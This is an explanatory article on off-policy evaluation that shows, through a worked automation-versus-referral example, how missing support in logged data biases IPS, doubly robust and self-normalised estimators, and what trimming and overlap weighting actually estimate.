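# Evaluating a new AI decision policy from logged data when the logs lack support: trimming, overlap weights and their limits

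## What does it mean to evaluate a new policy from old logs?

Off-policy evaluation means using records of decisions made under an old rule to estimate how well a new rule would perform. It applies to systems that log many similar decisions, such as which advertisement to show, which treatment to suggest, or which request to settle without a person. The operator wants to know whether a revised version of the system would do better. A live trial would answer that, but it takes time and exposes people to a version that may be worse, so the operator usually turns to the log first.

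The log shows the outcome of the action the system took, but not the outcomes of the actions it passed over. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a doctor who finds out how a patient fared on the treatment given, but never how the same patient would have fared on another. Statistical methods can make up for much of this missing information if the old policy sometimes made the choices the new one would make, but the log has no evidence about choices the old policy never made. Causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies the effects of actions, has two standard remedies. Trimming drops the cases that the log covers badly, and overlap weighting gives more weight to cases the log covers better. Both change the quantity being estimated, so it helps to define the original quantity exactly.

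### Notation and a running example

A context x is the information available to the system before it acts, and an action a is what it then does. The reward r is the recorded outcome, scored as a number. A policy gives the probability π(a|x) of each action in each context. The logging policy π₀ is the old policy that produced the records, and the candidate policy π is the new one. The propensity of a logged action is π₀(a|x), the probability with which the logging policy chose it. *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) uses these terms for both recommender systems and language-model interfaces; for a language model, the action is the whole response.

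Write μ(a,x) for the mean reward of action a in context x. The value of a policy is then

V(π) = E[ Σₐ π(a|x) μ(a,x) ],

where the expectation runs over contexts as they arrive. In each context one averages the mean rewards of the actions, weighted by how often the policy would take them, and then averages over contexts.

Suppose a system either acts on a case automatically or refers it to a person. The reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

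| Type of case | Share of cases | Old policy acts automatically | Success when acting | Success when referring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 60% | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Unclear | 30% | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Rare | 10% | 0 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

The candidate policy always acts. Its true value is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.67. The old policy succeeds in 0.75 of routine cases, 0.69 of unclear ones and 0.7 of rare ones, for a value of 0.727. So the candidate is worse by 5.7 percentage points, and a sound evaluation should show this.

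The evaluator has only the log, not the two right-hand columns. In 1,000 typical records, the old policy acts automatically on 330 cases (300 routine and 30 unclear) and succeeds in 258 of them, or 78%. The referred cases succeed 70% of the time. Comparing these rates would wrongly suggest that the system should act automatically more often, because the old policy acted mostly on the easy cases.

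### Three estimators

One way to correct for this is to model the rewards. The direct method fits a function μ̂(a,x) to the log, by regression or some other learning algorithm, and puts its predictions in place of the true means:

V̂_DM = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₐ π(a|xᵢ) μ̂(a,xᵢ).

The accuracy of the estimate now depends on the reward model. Dudík and colleagues point out that this model is usually fitted without considering the new policy, so it may be accurate for choices the old policy often made but poor for those the new one would often make. More data may not fix the problem: Agarwal and Kakade (2019), in *Off-policy Evaluation and Learning*, give the example of a linear model fitted to a strongly non-linear reward, where the error remains however much data is logged.

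Inverse propensity scoring (IPS) does without a reward model. It averages the logged rewards after multiplying each by an importance weight, the candidate's probability for the logged action divided by the logging policy's:

V̂_IPS = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ rᵢ, with wᵢ = π(aᵢ|xᵢ) / π₀(aᵢ|xᵢ).

In the example, a routine case that the old policy handled automatically has weight 1/0.5 = 2, because it stands for itself and for one similar case that went to a person. An unclear case handled automatically has weight 1/0.1 = 10. Referred cases have weight 0, since the candidate policy would never refer a case. This weighting adds variance, which grows roughly with the square of the weights according to Agarwal and Kakade's analysis. With 1,000 records, the standard error of the IPS estimate here is about 0.05, against 0.015 for a live trial of the same size, mostly because about thirty unclear cases each count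 ten times.

The doubly robust estimator starts from the direct method and uses the weighted records to correct it:

V̂_DR = (1/n) Σᵢ { Σₐ π(a|xᵢ) μ̂(a,xᵢ) + wᵢ [rᵢ − μ̂(aᵢ,xᵢ)] }.

The term in square brackets is the reward model's error on a logged action. If the model is good, these errors are small, so large weights distort the estimate less. If the model is poor but the propensities are right, the correction removes the model's bias on average. Dudík and colleagues show that the estimator's bias is the average of the reward model's error multiplied by the relative error in the propensities, so the bias is zero if either error is zero.

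They also tested this on nine public classification datasets, hiding the outcome of every label except one chosen at random. IPS and the doubly robust estimator were unbiased in these tests, the direct method had a much larger bias, and the doubly robust estimator had a lower overall error than IPS. This is good evidence for the doubly robust estimator under favorable conditions, because the simulated logging policy chose uniformly among all the labels and so gave every action a fair chance of appearing in the log. Even then, the doubly robust estimator can have a larger error than IPS if the reward model is wrong, according to *Estimators*, a page in the documentation of the Open Bandit Pipeline software library.

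### What the estimators take for granted

All three estimators work only if the log records everything that influenced both the choice of action and the reward. Liao, Ren and Yang (2026), in *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, use driving logs to show what goes wrong otherwise. Bad weather may make drivers brake and also make accidents more likely, so if the log omits the weather, braking will look dangerous.

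*Offline Recommender System Evaluation under Unobserved Confounding* (Jeunen and London, 2023) shows how far off the answer can be. In its artificial example, one item earns a reward of 1 from one kind of user and 0 from the other, while a second item earns 0.7 from everybody. Suppose the two kinds are equally common, the old policy shows users the better item for them nine times in ten, and the log omits which kind each user was. IPS with propensities estimated from raw counts then gives the first item a value of 0.9, though showing it to everyone would earn 0.5. In simulations with two million records, the method kept choosing the wrong item unless the old policy was close to random, and the standard check that the weights average 1 did not detect the error.

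Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026) note in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* that a system is safe from this by construction if it draws its actions at random from probabilities it computes and stores. The running example is protected as long as the software alone decides, based on the recorded case type. It would lose that protection if staff pulled difficult-looking cases out of the automatic queue and the log did not record it.

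Rewards must also be stable. Agarwal and Kakade observe that the estimate strictly describes what would have happened if the candidate policy had been running when the log was made. It forecasts future performance only if contexts and rewards keep the same distribution. *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity* (2025) notes that standard uses of IPS and the doubly robust estimator treat a policy's past value as its future value, although conversion rates in content recommendation, for example, change over time. Douglas and colleagues describe a related condition, consistency, which requires that the reward in one case depend only on the action in that case. Referral could easily break this condition, because a person with forty cases may do worse on each than a person with ten.

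Then there is support, the set of context-action pairs to which the logging policy gives a probability above zero. The logging policy has full support for a candidate if

π₀(a|x) > 0 wherever π(a|x) > 0.

Whether the support condition holds depends on the new policy. If the old policy never takes some action, that gap doesn't affect the evaluation of a new policy that never takes it either. In the example, the condition fails for exactly one pair of case and action, which is acting automatically on a rare case.

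Such failures are common. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, give the example of recommenders with large catalogues, where the old policy may have given only a small percentage of the items any chance of being shown. They also expect designers to deliberately keep the old policy from taking poor actions, to protect users. Natsubori, Ushiku and Saito (2026), in *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits*, add the more extreme cases of a logging policy that always takes the same action in a given context and an action that did not exist when the log was made. Liao and colleagues treat thin coverage, unrecorded causes and changed environments as separate problems that often occur together. The distinction matters in practice because even complete records from an unchanging environment contain no outcomes for actions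 that nobody took.

### What IPS leaves out

Sachdeva and colleagues work out exactly what goes missing. Let U(x) be the set of actions with π₀(a|x) = 0. Such actions never occur in the log, so the expected value of the IPS estimate contains only the others:

E[V̂_IPS] = E[ Σ_{a∉U(x)} π₀(a|x) · (π(a|x)/π₀(a|x)) · μ(a,x) ]

= E[ Σ_{a∉U(x)} π(a|x) μ(a,x) ]

= V(π) − E[ Σ_{a∈U(x)} π(a|x) μ(a,x) ].

The weights are chosen so that the propensities cancel in the second line. With full support, U(x) contains no action the candidate would take, so the last term is zero and IPS is unbiased. Without full support, IPS falls short on average by exactly the expected reward on the unsupported actions, as if those actions had a reward of zero.

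In the example, 1,000 records contain on average 240 successes among the routine cases handled automatically and 18 among the unclear ones. Weighting gives 240 × 2 + 18 × 10 = 660, so IPS tends to 0.66. The true value is 0.67. IPS misses the 0.01 contributed by the rare cases, which make up 10% of all cases and have a success rate of 0.1.

Suppose the same evaluator counts failures instead. The log holds on average 60 failures among routine cases handled automatically and 12 among unclear ones, and 60 × 2 + 12 × 10 = 240. IPS therefore estimates the candidate's failure rate as 0.24, when the true rate is 0.33. The estimated success rate of 0.66 and failure rate of 0.24 add up to only 0.9 because the rare cases have dropped out of both. The two estimates also support opposite decisions. The old policy has a success rate of 0.727 and a failure rate of 0.273, so the candidate looks worse than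 the old policy if the evaluator counts successes but better if the evaluator counts failures.

The estimate that counted successes was nearly right, but this had little to do with the method. Acting on rare cases almost always fails, so a score of zero was a good guess. Zero is fairly often a reasonable guess when designers keep bad actions out of the log. When the estimate counts failures instead, the same zero means that the new policy never fails on exactly the cases the old policy did not act on. This error is dangerous in an audit of harm because it makes the new policy look safer than it is.

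Sachdeva and colleagues saw the effect in experiments on learning a policy from logs. When they shifted the rewards from a scale of 0 to 1 down to a scale of −1 to 0, which doesn't change which policy is best, the policies learned with plain IPS became much worse. They describe a good policy worth −0.1 and a bad one worth −0.7 that makes 60% of its decisions outside the support. If those unsupported decisions all earn −1, they account for −0.6 of the bad policy's value. IPS leaves that out and estimates the bad policy's value at −0.1, the same as the good one's, no matter how long the log is.

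One common variant of IPS subtracts a constant β from every reward before weighting and adds it back afterwards, but this does not remove the dependence on coding. *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation* recommends the variant because a good choice of β lowers the variance, and with full support the estimate stays unbiased. In the example, however, the estimate tends to 0.66 + 0.1β, so β acts as the assumed success rate of automatic action on rare cases. Setting β = 0 gives plain IPS, and β = 1 gives 0.76, the same result as counting failures and converting back to a success rate. Only β = 0.1 gives the right answer, and a β chosen to reduce variance need not equal 0.1.

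Self-normalised IPS divides the weighted sum of rewards by the sum of the weights. *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that adding a constant to the reward then shifts the estimate by the same constant. The two codings therefore agree here, giving 0.66/0.9 ≈ 0.733 for success and 0.267 for failure. But 0.733 is too favourable, because it is the candidate's success rate on routine and unclear cases alone, which is the quantity that trimming is meant to estimate. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) notes that, in general, once support fails, the weights no longer average 1 and the self-normalised estimate is no longer guaranteed to converge to the true value.

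Where the log has no records of an action, the doubly robust estimator relies on the reward model's prediction. Its correction term needs records, so it can't correct the model's errors on unsupported actions, and they remain in the estimate. In the example, the estimate converges to 0.66 plus a tenth of the predicted success rate for acting on rare cases. A model that treats rare cases like unclear ones predicts 0.6, which gives 0.72. A model that predicts 0.7, the success rate of referral, gives 0.73, which is enough to put the candidate ahead of the old policy. The log can't be used to check which prediction is closer to the truth, because it has no records of acting on rare cases.

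*Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (Khan, Saveski and Ugander, 2024) splits the new policy's value into a part from the region the old policy covered, which the log identifies, and a part from the region it did not cover, which the log does not identify. Here the parts are 0.66 and 0.01. With a long enough log, every estimator above gets the first part right (the doubly robust one because of its correction term), and they differ only in the number they supply for the second. Agarwal and Kakade state that if two policies systematically disagree on some fraction of contexts, in general no estimator can avoid a bias of the order of that fraction.

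### Exactly zero and merely small

Low probability and zero probability cause different problems, though they can look alike in a log. Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022) distinguish them in *Positivity*, whose title is the epidemiologists' term for support. When some people could not have received a treatment, its effect on the whole population is not identifiable, so even unlimited data of the same kind would not determine it. If the treatment was possible but unlikely, the effect is identifiable but hard to estimate from the available sample.

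Suppose the old policy had acted automatically on 1% of rare cases instead of none. Those records would have weight 100, and the IPS estimate of the failure rate would be unbiased, with an expected value of 0.33. With a log of 1,000 records, the estimate would still be nearly useless, because the log would contain only one such record on average, and more than a third of logs that size would contain none. Its typical error (root mean square) would be about 0.10. The error is also about 0.10 with logs from the original policy, which never acts on rare cases, but nearly all of that is bias. With 100,000 records, the error falls to 0.01 for the policy that acted 1% of the time and stays at 0.09 for the one that never did. An evaluator using the original policy's log would then report a failure rate of 0.24 with a standard error below 0.004, although the true rate is 0.33.

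Douglas and colleagues derive the general rule that variance shrinks as the log grows but the bias from unsupported actions does not. In a small log, they add, including a rarely taken action can produce more total error than leaving it out. Their simulation shows how much data is needed when probabilities are small. It has 10,000 possible actions, and the candidate policy spreads its choices over the ten best. If the old policy chose uniformly, only one record in a thousand contains an action the candidate would choose. When logging favoured promising actions, 1,000 records gave the same accuracy as 100,000 records from uniform logging.

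Counts alone are not enough to distinguish the two situations. Zivich and colleagues show a table in which all fifteen people of one type took the treatment. This could happen in a population where going untreated was impossible, or in one where 1% of that type go untreated, since a sample of fifteen would miss them about six times in seven. In epidemiology, only background knowledge can distinguish these possibilities. An automated system's logs can provide better evidence if they include its propensities. For the rare cases that were referred, the logged propensity of referral would be 0.99 under a policy that occasionally acts on such cases and 1 under a policy that never does.

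## How much of the new policy do the logs cover?

An evaluator can check coverage before looking at any rewards, because the checks need only contexts, actions and propensities. It is better to do them first, since someone who has already seen a favourable estimate has a reason to judge the log leniently.

### The unsupported share

The basic quantity is the share of the candidate's decisions that the old policy had no chance of making. Sachdeva and colleagues call it support divergence and define it as

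D = E[ Σ_{a∈U(x)} π(a|x) ],

where U(x) is again the set of actions with π₀(a|x) = 0. In the example D is 0.1, the share of rare cases. With rewards between 0 and 1, the unlogged decisions can add anything from 0 to D to the candidate's value. That range is wider than the 0.057 separating the two policies, so the gap alone could decide the comparison.

With two actions and stored propensities, the evaluator can estimate D by counting the records in which referral had probability 1. With more actions this no longer works, because the propensity of the logged action doesn't reveal which of the others had probability zero. The evaluator can rerun the old policy on the logged contexts, if the old policy still exists. Otherwise the average importance weight will do, as Sachdeva and colleagues prove:

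E[w] = E[ Σ_{a∉U(x)} π(a|x) ] = 1 − D.

The propensities cancel as they did in the earlier IPS calculation, but with every reward set to 1. In the example, routine cases contribute 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 to the average weight and unclear cases contribute 0.03 × 10 = 0.3, for a total of 0.9.

The average is noisy when some weights are large. With 10,000 records, its standard error here is about 0.018, so a gap of 0.1 is easy to detect, but with 100 records the standard error is 0.18. A log of 100 records contains about three unclear cases handled automatically, and each adds 0.1 to the average, so one extra case brings the average to 1 and hides the gap. Counting the certain referrals gives a standard error of 0.03 on the same 100 records, so the direct count is much better where it is possible.

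Sachdeva and colleagues also give a guarantee based on the smallest positive propensity, p. With n records, the average weight differs from its expected value by more than ε with probability at most 2·exp(−2nε²p²). In the example, where p is 0.1, the guarantee requires about 74,000 records for an error of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence. This is conservative, since the actual variance implies that about 5,200 would be enough. The number required by the guarantee rises quickly as p falls, and would be a hundred times larger if p were 0.01.

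An average below 1 can also result from wrongly recorded propensities. *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods* (2016), which describes a test-bed of logged advertising data, uses the same average to check for this error, since correct propensities should give 1 for any new policy. If the old policy had full support but every stored propensity were a ninth too high, the average would also be 0.9. Splitting the log by type of case helps to distinguish the two causes. In the example, the average is 1 for routine and unclear cases and 0 for rare ones, whereas a uniform recording error would lower all three.

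A cruder check is to count how often each action occurs in the log. In *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support*, Tran-The, Gupta and colleagues (2021) suggest plotting these counts in descending order and relying on the log only for the actions before the steep drop. The running example would pass easily, with 330 automatic actions in 1,000 records, even though none of them was on a rare case. The counts are therefore informative only when made separately for each type of context.

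### Effective sample size

Coverage can also be thin without being absent, and the usual measure of thinness is the effective sample size,

nₑ = (Σᵢ wᵢ)² / Σᵢ wᵢ².

Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, derives the effective sample size, nₑ, from the variance of a weighted average. If the outcomes are independent with the same variance σ², and the weights are fixed numbers, the weighted average has variance σ²·Σw²/(Σw)², which is σ²/nₑ. So nₑ is the number of equally weighted outcomes that would give the same precision. In the example, the average weight is 0.9 and the average squared weight is 4.2, so the effective sample size of the 1,000 records is 1,000 × 0.9²/4.2, or about 193. In a more extreme case, Owen's simulation of a software project running very late, 10,000 weighted draws had an effective sample size of about five because one draw had 43% of the total weight.

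The effective sample size can be high even when the log does not cover the candidate. The table compares three old policies that might have produced the log in the example. The candidate always acts, and its true value is 0.67.

| Old policy | Effective sample size | Average weight | Unsupported share | IPS tends to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the example, but acts on 1% of rare cases | 7% of records | 1.0 | 0 | 0.67 |
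| As in the example | 19% | 0.9 | 10% | 0.66 |
| Acts on every routine case, refers all others | 60% | 0.6 | 40% | 0.48 |

Effective sample size ranks these logs in exactly the wrong order because its formula uses only the weights of logged actions. An action that the logging policy takes with probability 1% occasionally appears in the logs with a weight of 100, which lowers the effective sample size. If that probability drops to zero, the action never appears and the effective sample size rises, even though the logs no longer contain any data on that action.

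Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, trace this and other flaws to the approximations behind the formula. The formula leaves out bias, so the effective sample size can be large even when the bias is large. It also leaves out the outcome, although the same weights can estimate one quantity well and another badly. In their example every weight equals 1, so the effective sample size equals the number of records, but the relative error in estimating an event's probability grows without limit as the event becomes rarer. This matters when auditing a system for rare harms, because a log of 1,000 cases will usually contain no examples of a failure that happens once in 10,000, even if the weights are equal. Mousavi and Elvira (2026), in *Beyond Effective Sample Size*, point out more generally that a large effective sample size shows only that the weights are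 not strongly concentrated.

Effective sample size is still useful for comparing logging conditions. Li (2026), in *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation*, tested it on rules that treat the highest-scoring fraction of a population, using simulated logging on five datasets. It separated the conditions in which IPS failed from those in which IPS worked fairly well, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.85, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It was weak at ranking candidates within one fixed log, which is the situation most evaluators are in, and no cut-off carried over from one setting to another. Li kept every propensity at 0.02 or more, which ruled out missing support, so the result applies only to thin coverage.

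Li's benchmark also shows that coverage depends on how often the old policy took the candidate's actions, so a more random old policy does not always give better coverage. When the old policy scored people in the same way as the candidate, making it less random hardly changed the effective sample size (a median of 0.56 of the records against 0.52). As the two policies disagreed more about whom to treat, the figure fell to 0.42 and then 0.19, and the failure rate of IPS at the least random setting rose from 8% to 13% and then 32%. *Counterfactual Learning of Stochastic Policies with Continuous Actions* (2020) uses the effective sample size together with the average weight and the confidence interval, which is sensible because the average weight reveals the gap that the effective sample size misses.

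### Recorded and estimated propensities

All of this assumes that the system stored its propensities when it acted. Many logs lack them, so the evaluator has to estimate them with a model that predicts the old policy's action from the context. The checks are then much less trustworthy, because they test the log against propensities estimated from that same log.

Suppose the evaluator in the example ignores the type of case and uses the overall frequency of acting, 0.33, as the propensity in every case. Every automatic action then has a weight of about 3. The average weight is 1, so the unsupported share appears to be zero, and the effective sample size rises from 19% to 33%. Both checks look better than they did with the true propensities, but the IPS estimate is now 0.78, much further from the true 0.67. Jeunen and London prove that whenever the propensities are the observed frequencies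 of the actions, those frequencies cancel and the expected weight is 1 for any candidate policy, so the average weight can't be used to detect missing support.

When Li replaced exact propensities with estimated ones, the share of test configurations in which IPS failed rose from 6.3% to between 37% and 63%, the largest deterioration from any change in the benchmark. Effective sample size also stopped being a useful warning of failure. Its score fell from 0.85 to about chance, and to 0.05 with a poor propensity model, where the configurations with the highest effective sample sizes were nearly always the ones that failed. The doubly robust estimator was almost unaffected, which is a good reason to prefer it when propensities are estimated. However, every action in these tests had some chance of being logged, so the reward model always had something to learn from.

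Logistic regression, the standard choice for estimating propensities, can hide a gap in the logs because it never returns a probability of exactly zero. It might estimate a 2% chance of automatic action on a rare case when the true chance is zero, and a check that every propensity is positive would then pass. Comparing predicted with actual counts for each type of case is a better test, but it needs enough cases. Among the 100 rare cases in a log of 1,000, the model predicts two automatic actions, and if it is right there is still about a one in eight chance of finding none. Among 1,000 rare cases it predicts twenty, and finding none is strong evidence that the true probability is zero or close to it.

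Deterministic rules are the extreme case. If the old system acted whenever a risk score was below some cut-off, its true propensities are all 0 or 1. A smooth model fitted to that log may return 0.4 or 0.6 near the cut-off, and weighting by those estimates substitutes cases on one side for similar cases on the other. But none of the cases were assigned at random, so the comparison depends entirely on the assumption that the two sides are alike. Li describes weighting from a deterministic log as unidentified, not just noisy. The log can still be used for contexts where the old rule and the candidate make the same choice.

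### Why richer contexts make overlap harder

The remedy for omitted causes, such as the weather in the driving logs, is to record more about each context. Unfortunately this tends to make overlap worse. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, work out how much worse for the case of two actions. Write e(x) for the propensity of acting. Strict overlap requires a fixed margin η > 0 such that

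η ≤ e(x) ≤ 1 − η in every context.

Many estimators need this condition for their guarantees of accuracy. It looks like a mild requirement on each case separately, but it limits how much the cases that received one action can differ overall from those that received the other. When both actions are equally common, the gap between the two groups' means, averaged over p context variables, can be at most

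√(λ/p) · √(1/(η(1−η)) − 4),

where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the variables' covariance matrix and is large when the variables move together. Take independent variables, each with a standard deviation of 1, and a margin of η = 0.1. The average gap can then be at most 0.84 standard deviations with 10 variables, 0.27 with 100 and 0.08 with 1,000. This is a property of the population, so a longer log doesn't relax it.

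Under strict overlap, the old policy gives each of the two actions a probability of at least η in every context, so no classifier can guess the action from the context correctly more than 1 − η of the time. But small differences between the groups that received each action add up. If their means differ by a fifth of a standard deviation on each of 100 independent, normally distributed variables, the best classifier is right 84% of the time. With 400 such variables it is right 98% of the time, which rules out a margin of 0.1, since that would limit accuracy to 90%. D'Amour and colleagues show that the share of cases with propensities between η and 1 − η is at most the best classifier's error rate divided by η, so with 400 variables at most 23% of cases could have propensities between 0.1 and 0.9.

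So recording more variables makes hidden causes less likely, but it usually also makes the action easier to predict from the context. However, if a few underlying factors drive most of the variables, λ grows with p and the bound stays loose. And if the old policy used only a handful of variables, overlap in those is enough, whatever else the log contains. This is often true of automated systems with stored propensities. In the example, the old policy looked only at the type of case, so a thousand further variables would leave its propensities unchanged, and the evaluator could use them in the reward model without reducing overlap. Where propensities have to be estimated, D'Amour and colleagues suggest looking for ways to remove information about the action without reintroducing confounding, for instance by leaving out variables that affect the reward only through the action. Generated text,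 where the action is a whole response, needs its own coverage measures.

### Narrow intervals around wrong answers

A confidence interval cannot replace these checks. In *When Offline Evaluation Misleads*, Lee, Dash and colleagues (2026) present a diagnostic protocol for systems that choose marketing messages and receive the real result, such as a purchase, only weeks later. Its five steps check whether the quick substitute reward moves in the same direction as the real result, whether a context-dependent policy is worth having, whether the system can learn from the reward, whether the off-policy estimates are sound, and how long the delay will postpone a verdict. The fourth step addresses what they call the interval trap.

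They demonstrated this problem on logs from the fashion retailer ZOZOTOWN, with about 10,000 impressions and 80 items. They estimated the click rate of a policy that had also run live, so they knew the true value was 0.00420. The direct method gave a 95% interval of 0.00438 to 0.00474, which excludes the true value. The intervals from IPS and the doubly robust estimator included it but were about twenty times wider. Their width, roughly 0.008, was nearly twice the click rate, so they were of little help in choosing a policy.

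The same thing happened on a public dataset of forest types, recast as a decision problem with seven actions and 15,000 records. The direct method's interval ran from 0.679 to 0.688, below the true value of 0.729. In synthetic data, the direct method again had the narrowest interval and the largest error, about 0.10, which did not shrink as the log grew from 500 records to 50,000. Lee and colleagues attribute the error to a misspecified reward model combined with limited overlap, and accept that a richer model could do better. The interval measures how much the estimate would vary from one log to another, so it does not include an error that a wrong model repeats on every log.

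Their protocol therefore calls for a doubly robust estimate, a bootstrap percentile interval, and a check on how many logged actions match the candidate policy's choices. If the old policy chose uniformly among K actions, a candidate that always chooses the same action matches about one record in K. With 80 items and 10,000 impressions, about 125 records would match, and at ZOZOTOWN's click rate they would contain half a click on average. That is too little data for any estimator that relies on matching records to detect a small improvement.

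The weighted intervals did well in these tests partly because the logging was uniform and covered every action. As the running example showed, missing support can also make a weighted estimate precise but wrong, so its interval is trustworthy only once the unsupported share has been found to be small. Lee and colleagues set no numerical thresholds for any of the steps and treat a pass only as a reason to go on to a live test.

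## What does trimming estimate?

Trimming drops the contexts in which the old policy gave too little probability to one of the actions, and estimates values on the contexts that remain. If A is the set of contexts kept, the estimand changes from V(π) to

V_A(π) = E[ Σₐ π(a|x) μ(a,x) | x ∈ A ],

which is the candidate's value in a smaller population.

Sometimes the smaller population is the one people care about. *Asymptotic causal inference with observational studies trimmed by the estimated propensity scores* (Yang and Ding, 2017) gives the example of a chemotherapy for breast cancer that no patient with stage I disease has ever received. Clinicians redefine the study to cover stages II to IV. If nobody plans to give the drug at stage I, the narrower study still answers the clinical question. In the running example, however, the candidate would act on rare cases, so an estimate that drops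 them leaves out something the evaluator needs to know.

| Cases kept | Share of all cases | Candidate | Old policy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.670 | 0.727 | −0.057 |
| Routine and unclear | 90% | 0.733 | 0.730 | +0.003 |
| Routine only | 60% | 0.800 | 0.750 | +0.050 |

Without the rare cases, the candidate's value is (0.48 + 0.18)/0.9 = 0.733 and the old policy's is (0.45 + 0.207)/0.9 = 0.730. The candidate is therefore 0.3 percentage points better on the remaining cases, although it is 5.7 points worse overall. Both comparisons are correct for their own populations. The sign of the difference changes because the rare cases lower the candidate's value relative to the old policy's by 0.1 × (0.7 − 0.1) = 0.06, which is more than the overall difference of 0.057.

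A log of 1,000 records is too short to distinguish a lead of 0.003 from zero, because that would take more than 300,000 records. But a longer log would only make the estimate for the same 90% of cases more precise, so it would not correct the answer.

*A Unified Framework for Causal Estimand Selection* (Barnard, Huling and Wolfson, 2024) separates two kinds of error. Statistical bias is the difference between an estimator's average value and the quantity it targets. Estimand mismatch is the difference between that quantity and the one the researcher originally wanted. In the example, a good estimator on the trimmed log has no statistical bias, but the mismatch is 0.003 − (−0.057) = 0.060. Standard errors and confidence intervals do not include this mismatch. Nethery, Mealli and Dominici (2018) similarly note that in studies meant to influence policy, the trimmed result may not represent the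 population policymakers care about.

### Choosing the cut-off

Researchers used to pick cut-offs by various informal rules, such as dropping every untreated person whose propensity was below the lowest one among the treated. Crump, Hotz and colleagues (2009), in *Dealing with Limited Overlap in Estimation of Average Treatment Effects*, replaced these with a systematic rule. It keeps the contexts with

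α ≤ e(x) ≤ 1 − α,

where e(x) is again the propensity of one of two actions, and α takes the value that minimises the variance of the estimated effect. The effect in question is the average difference in reward between the two actions, which in the example means acting automatically compared with referring.

The derivation is in an earlier working paper, *Moving the Goalposts* (Crump, Hotz and colleagues, 2006). Suppose that rewards have the same variance σ² in every context and under both actions. The difficulty of estimating the effect in a context is then proportional to

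k(x) = 1/e(x) + 1/(1 − e(x)) = 1/[e(x)(1 − e(x))].

This is 4 when the old policy chose evenly, 11 when it took one action a tenth of the time, and 101 when it took one action a hundredth of the time. With n records in all, and a set A containing a share q of the population, the best achievable variance for the average effect in A is

(σ²/n) · E[k(x) | x ∈ A] / q.

Dropping cases lowers q, which raises the variance, but dropping hard cases also lowers the average of k, which reduces the variance. If k̄ is the average of k in the set, the variance is proportional to qk̄/q². Adding a small share δ of cases with difficulty k increases the numerator by a proportion kδ/(qk̄) and the denominator by about 2δ/q. The variance therefore falls if k is below 2k̄ and rises if it is above.

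So the best set contains the cases that are at most twice as hard as the average case in the set. Since k depends only on the propensity and rises towards both 0 and 1, these cases lie in an interval centred on one half. The cut-off solves

1/[α(1 − α)] = 2 · E[ 1/[e(x)(1 − e(x))] | α ≤ e(x) ≤ 1 − α ].

If no case is more than twice as hard as the overall average, the rule keeps everyone.

The calculation uses propensities but no rewards. Crump and colleagues prefer the equal-variance version partly because an analyst who selects the sample without seeing outcomes can't choose it to favour a particular result. They also compared fixed cut-offs with the optimal one, using propensities that followed a range of beta distributions. Optimal trimming reduced the variance by a factor of up to ten. Keeping propensities between 0.1 and 0.9 gave a variance at most 4% above the optimum, while a cut-off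 of 0.01 sometimes gave a much higher variance. The common rule of thumb to discard every case with a propensity outside 0.1 to 0.9 comes from this comparison.

In the running example, the rule of thumb drops the rare cases and keeps the unclear ones, whose propensity of 0.1 is on the boundary. The variance-minimising rule also drops the unclear cases, because average k divided by share is 4/0.6, or about 6.7, for the routine cases alone and 6.4/0.9, or about 7.1, with the unclear cases included. (Both sets satisfy the equation, with α at about 0.15 and 0.09, so we have to compare their variances directly.) Among the routine cases, the candidate leads by 5 points. This estimate is the most precise in the example but also the furthest from the true difference of −5.7 points.

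Crump and colleagues accept that the selected subpopulation is usually not of interest in itself, and recommend reporting its effect alongside the estimate for the whole population. This is good advice when coverage is thin, but when support is missing, the log alone can't provide an estimate for the whole population.

The symmetrical interval also suits a release decision poorly. If the old policy always acted on some type of case, the log fully covers an always-acting candidate there, and every record has a weight of 1. The interval would still drop those cases, because the old policy never referred any of them. The candidate and the old policy differ only on cases that the old policy referred, so the evaluator needs the effect of acting on those cases. Crump and colleagues derive a one-sided rule for the effect on treated cases, which drops only cases with propensities near 1. The reverse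 rule, which drops only cases with propensities near 0, suits this example.

### Self-normalised IPS trims too

Self-normalised IPS also tends to 0.733 in the example, because dividing by the average weight of 0.9 rescales the supported decisions as if they were the whole population. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (Athey, Imbens and Ji, 2026) credits the method to Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), who introduced it to deal with propensity overfitting. This occurs when a learned policy scores well because of the weights that the logged decisions happen to receive.

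No step of this calculation drops a record, so an evaluator can easily miss that the population has changed. The estimate of 0.733 is the candidate's value on 90% of cases, while the old policy's average reward in the same log, 0.727, covers all of them. Comparing these two figures is a natural next step, and it shows the candidate ahead by 0.6 points. The lead falls to 0.3 points when both policies are evaluated on the same 90% of cases, and the candidate trails by 5.7 points when both are evaluated on every case.

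If the candidate policy randomises, self-normalised IPS trims decisions instead of whole contexts. A context in which the log covers half of the candidate's probability counts half as much as a fully covered one. The resulting population is harder to describe than one defined by an explicit cut-off. The average weight in the denominator estimates the share of the candidate's probability that the log covers, so anyone reporting the estimate can also report that share.

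### Cut-offs based on estimated propensities

If the system stored its propensities, the evaluator knows exactly which cases fall inside the cut-offs. Otherwise the evaluator has to estimate the propensities, and both the estimates and the trimmed population vary from one log to another.

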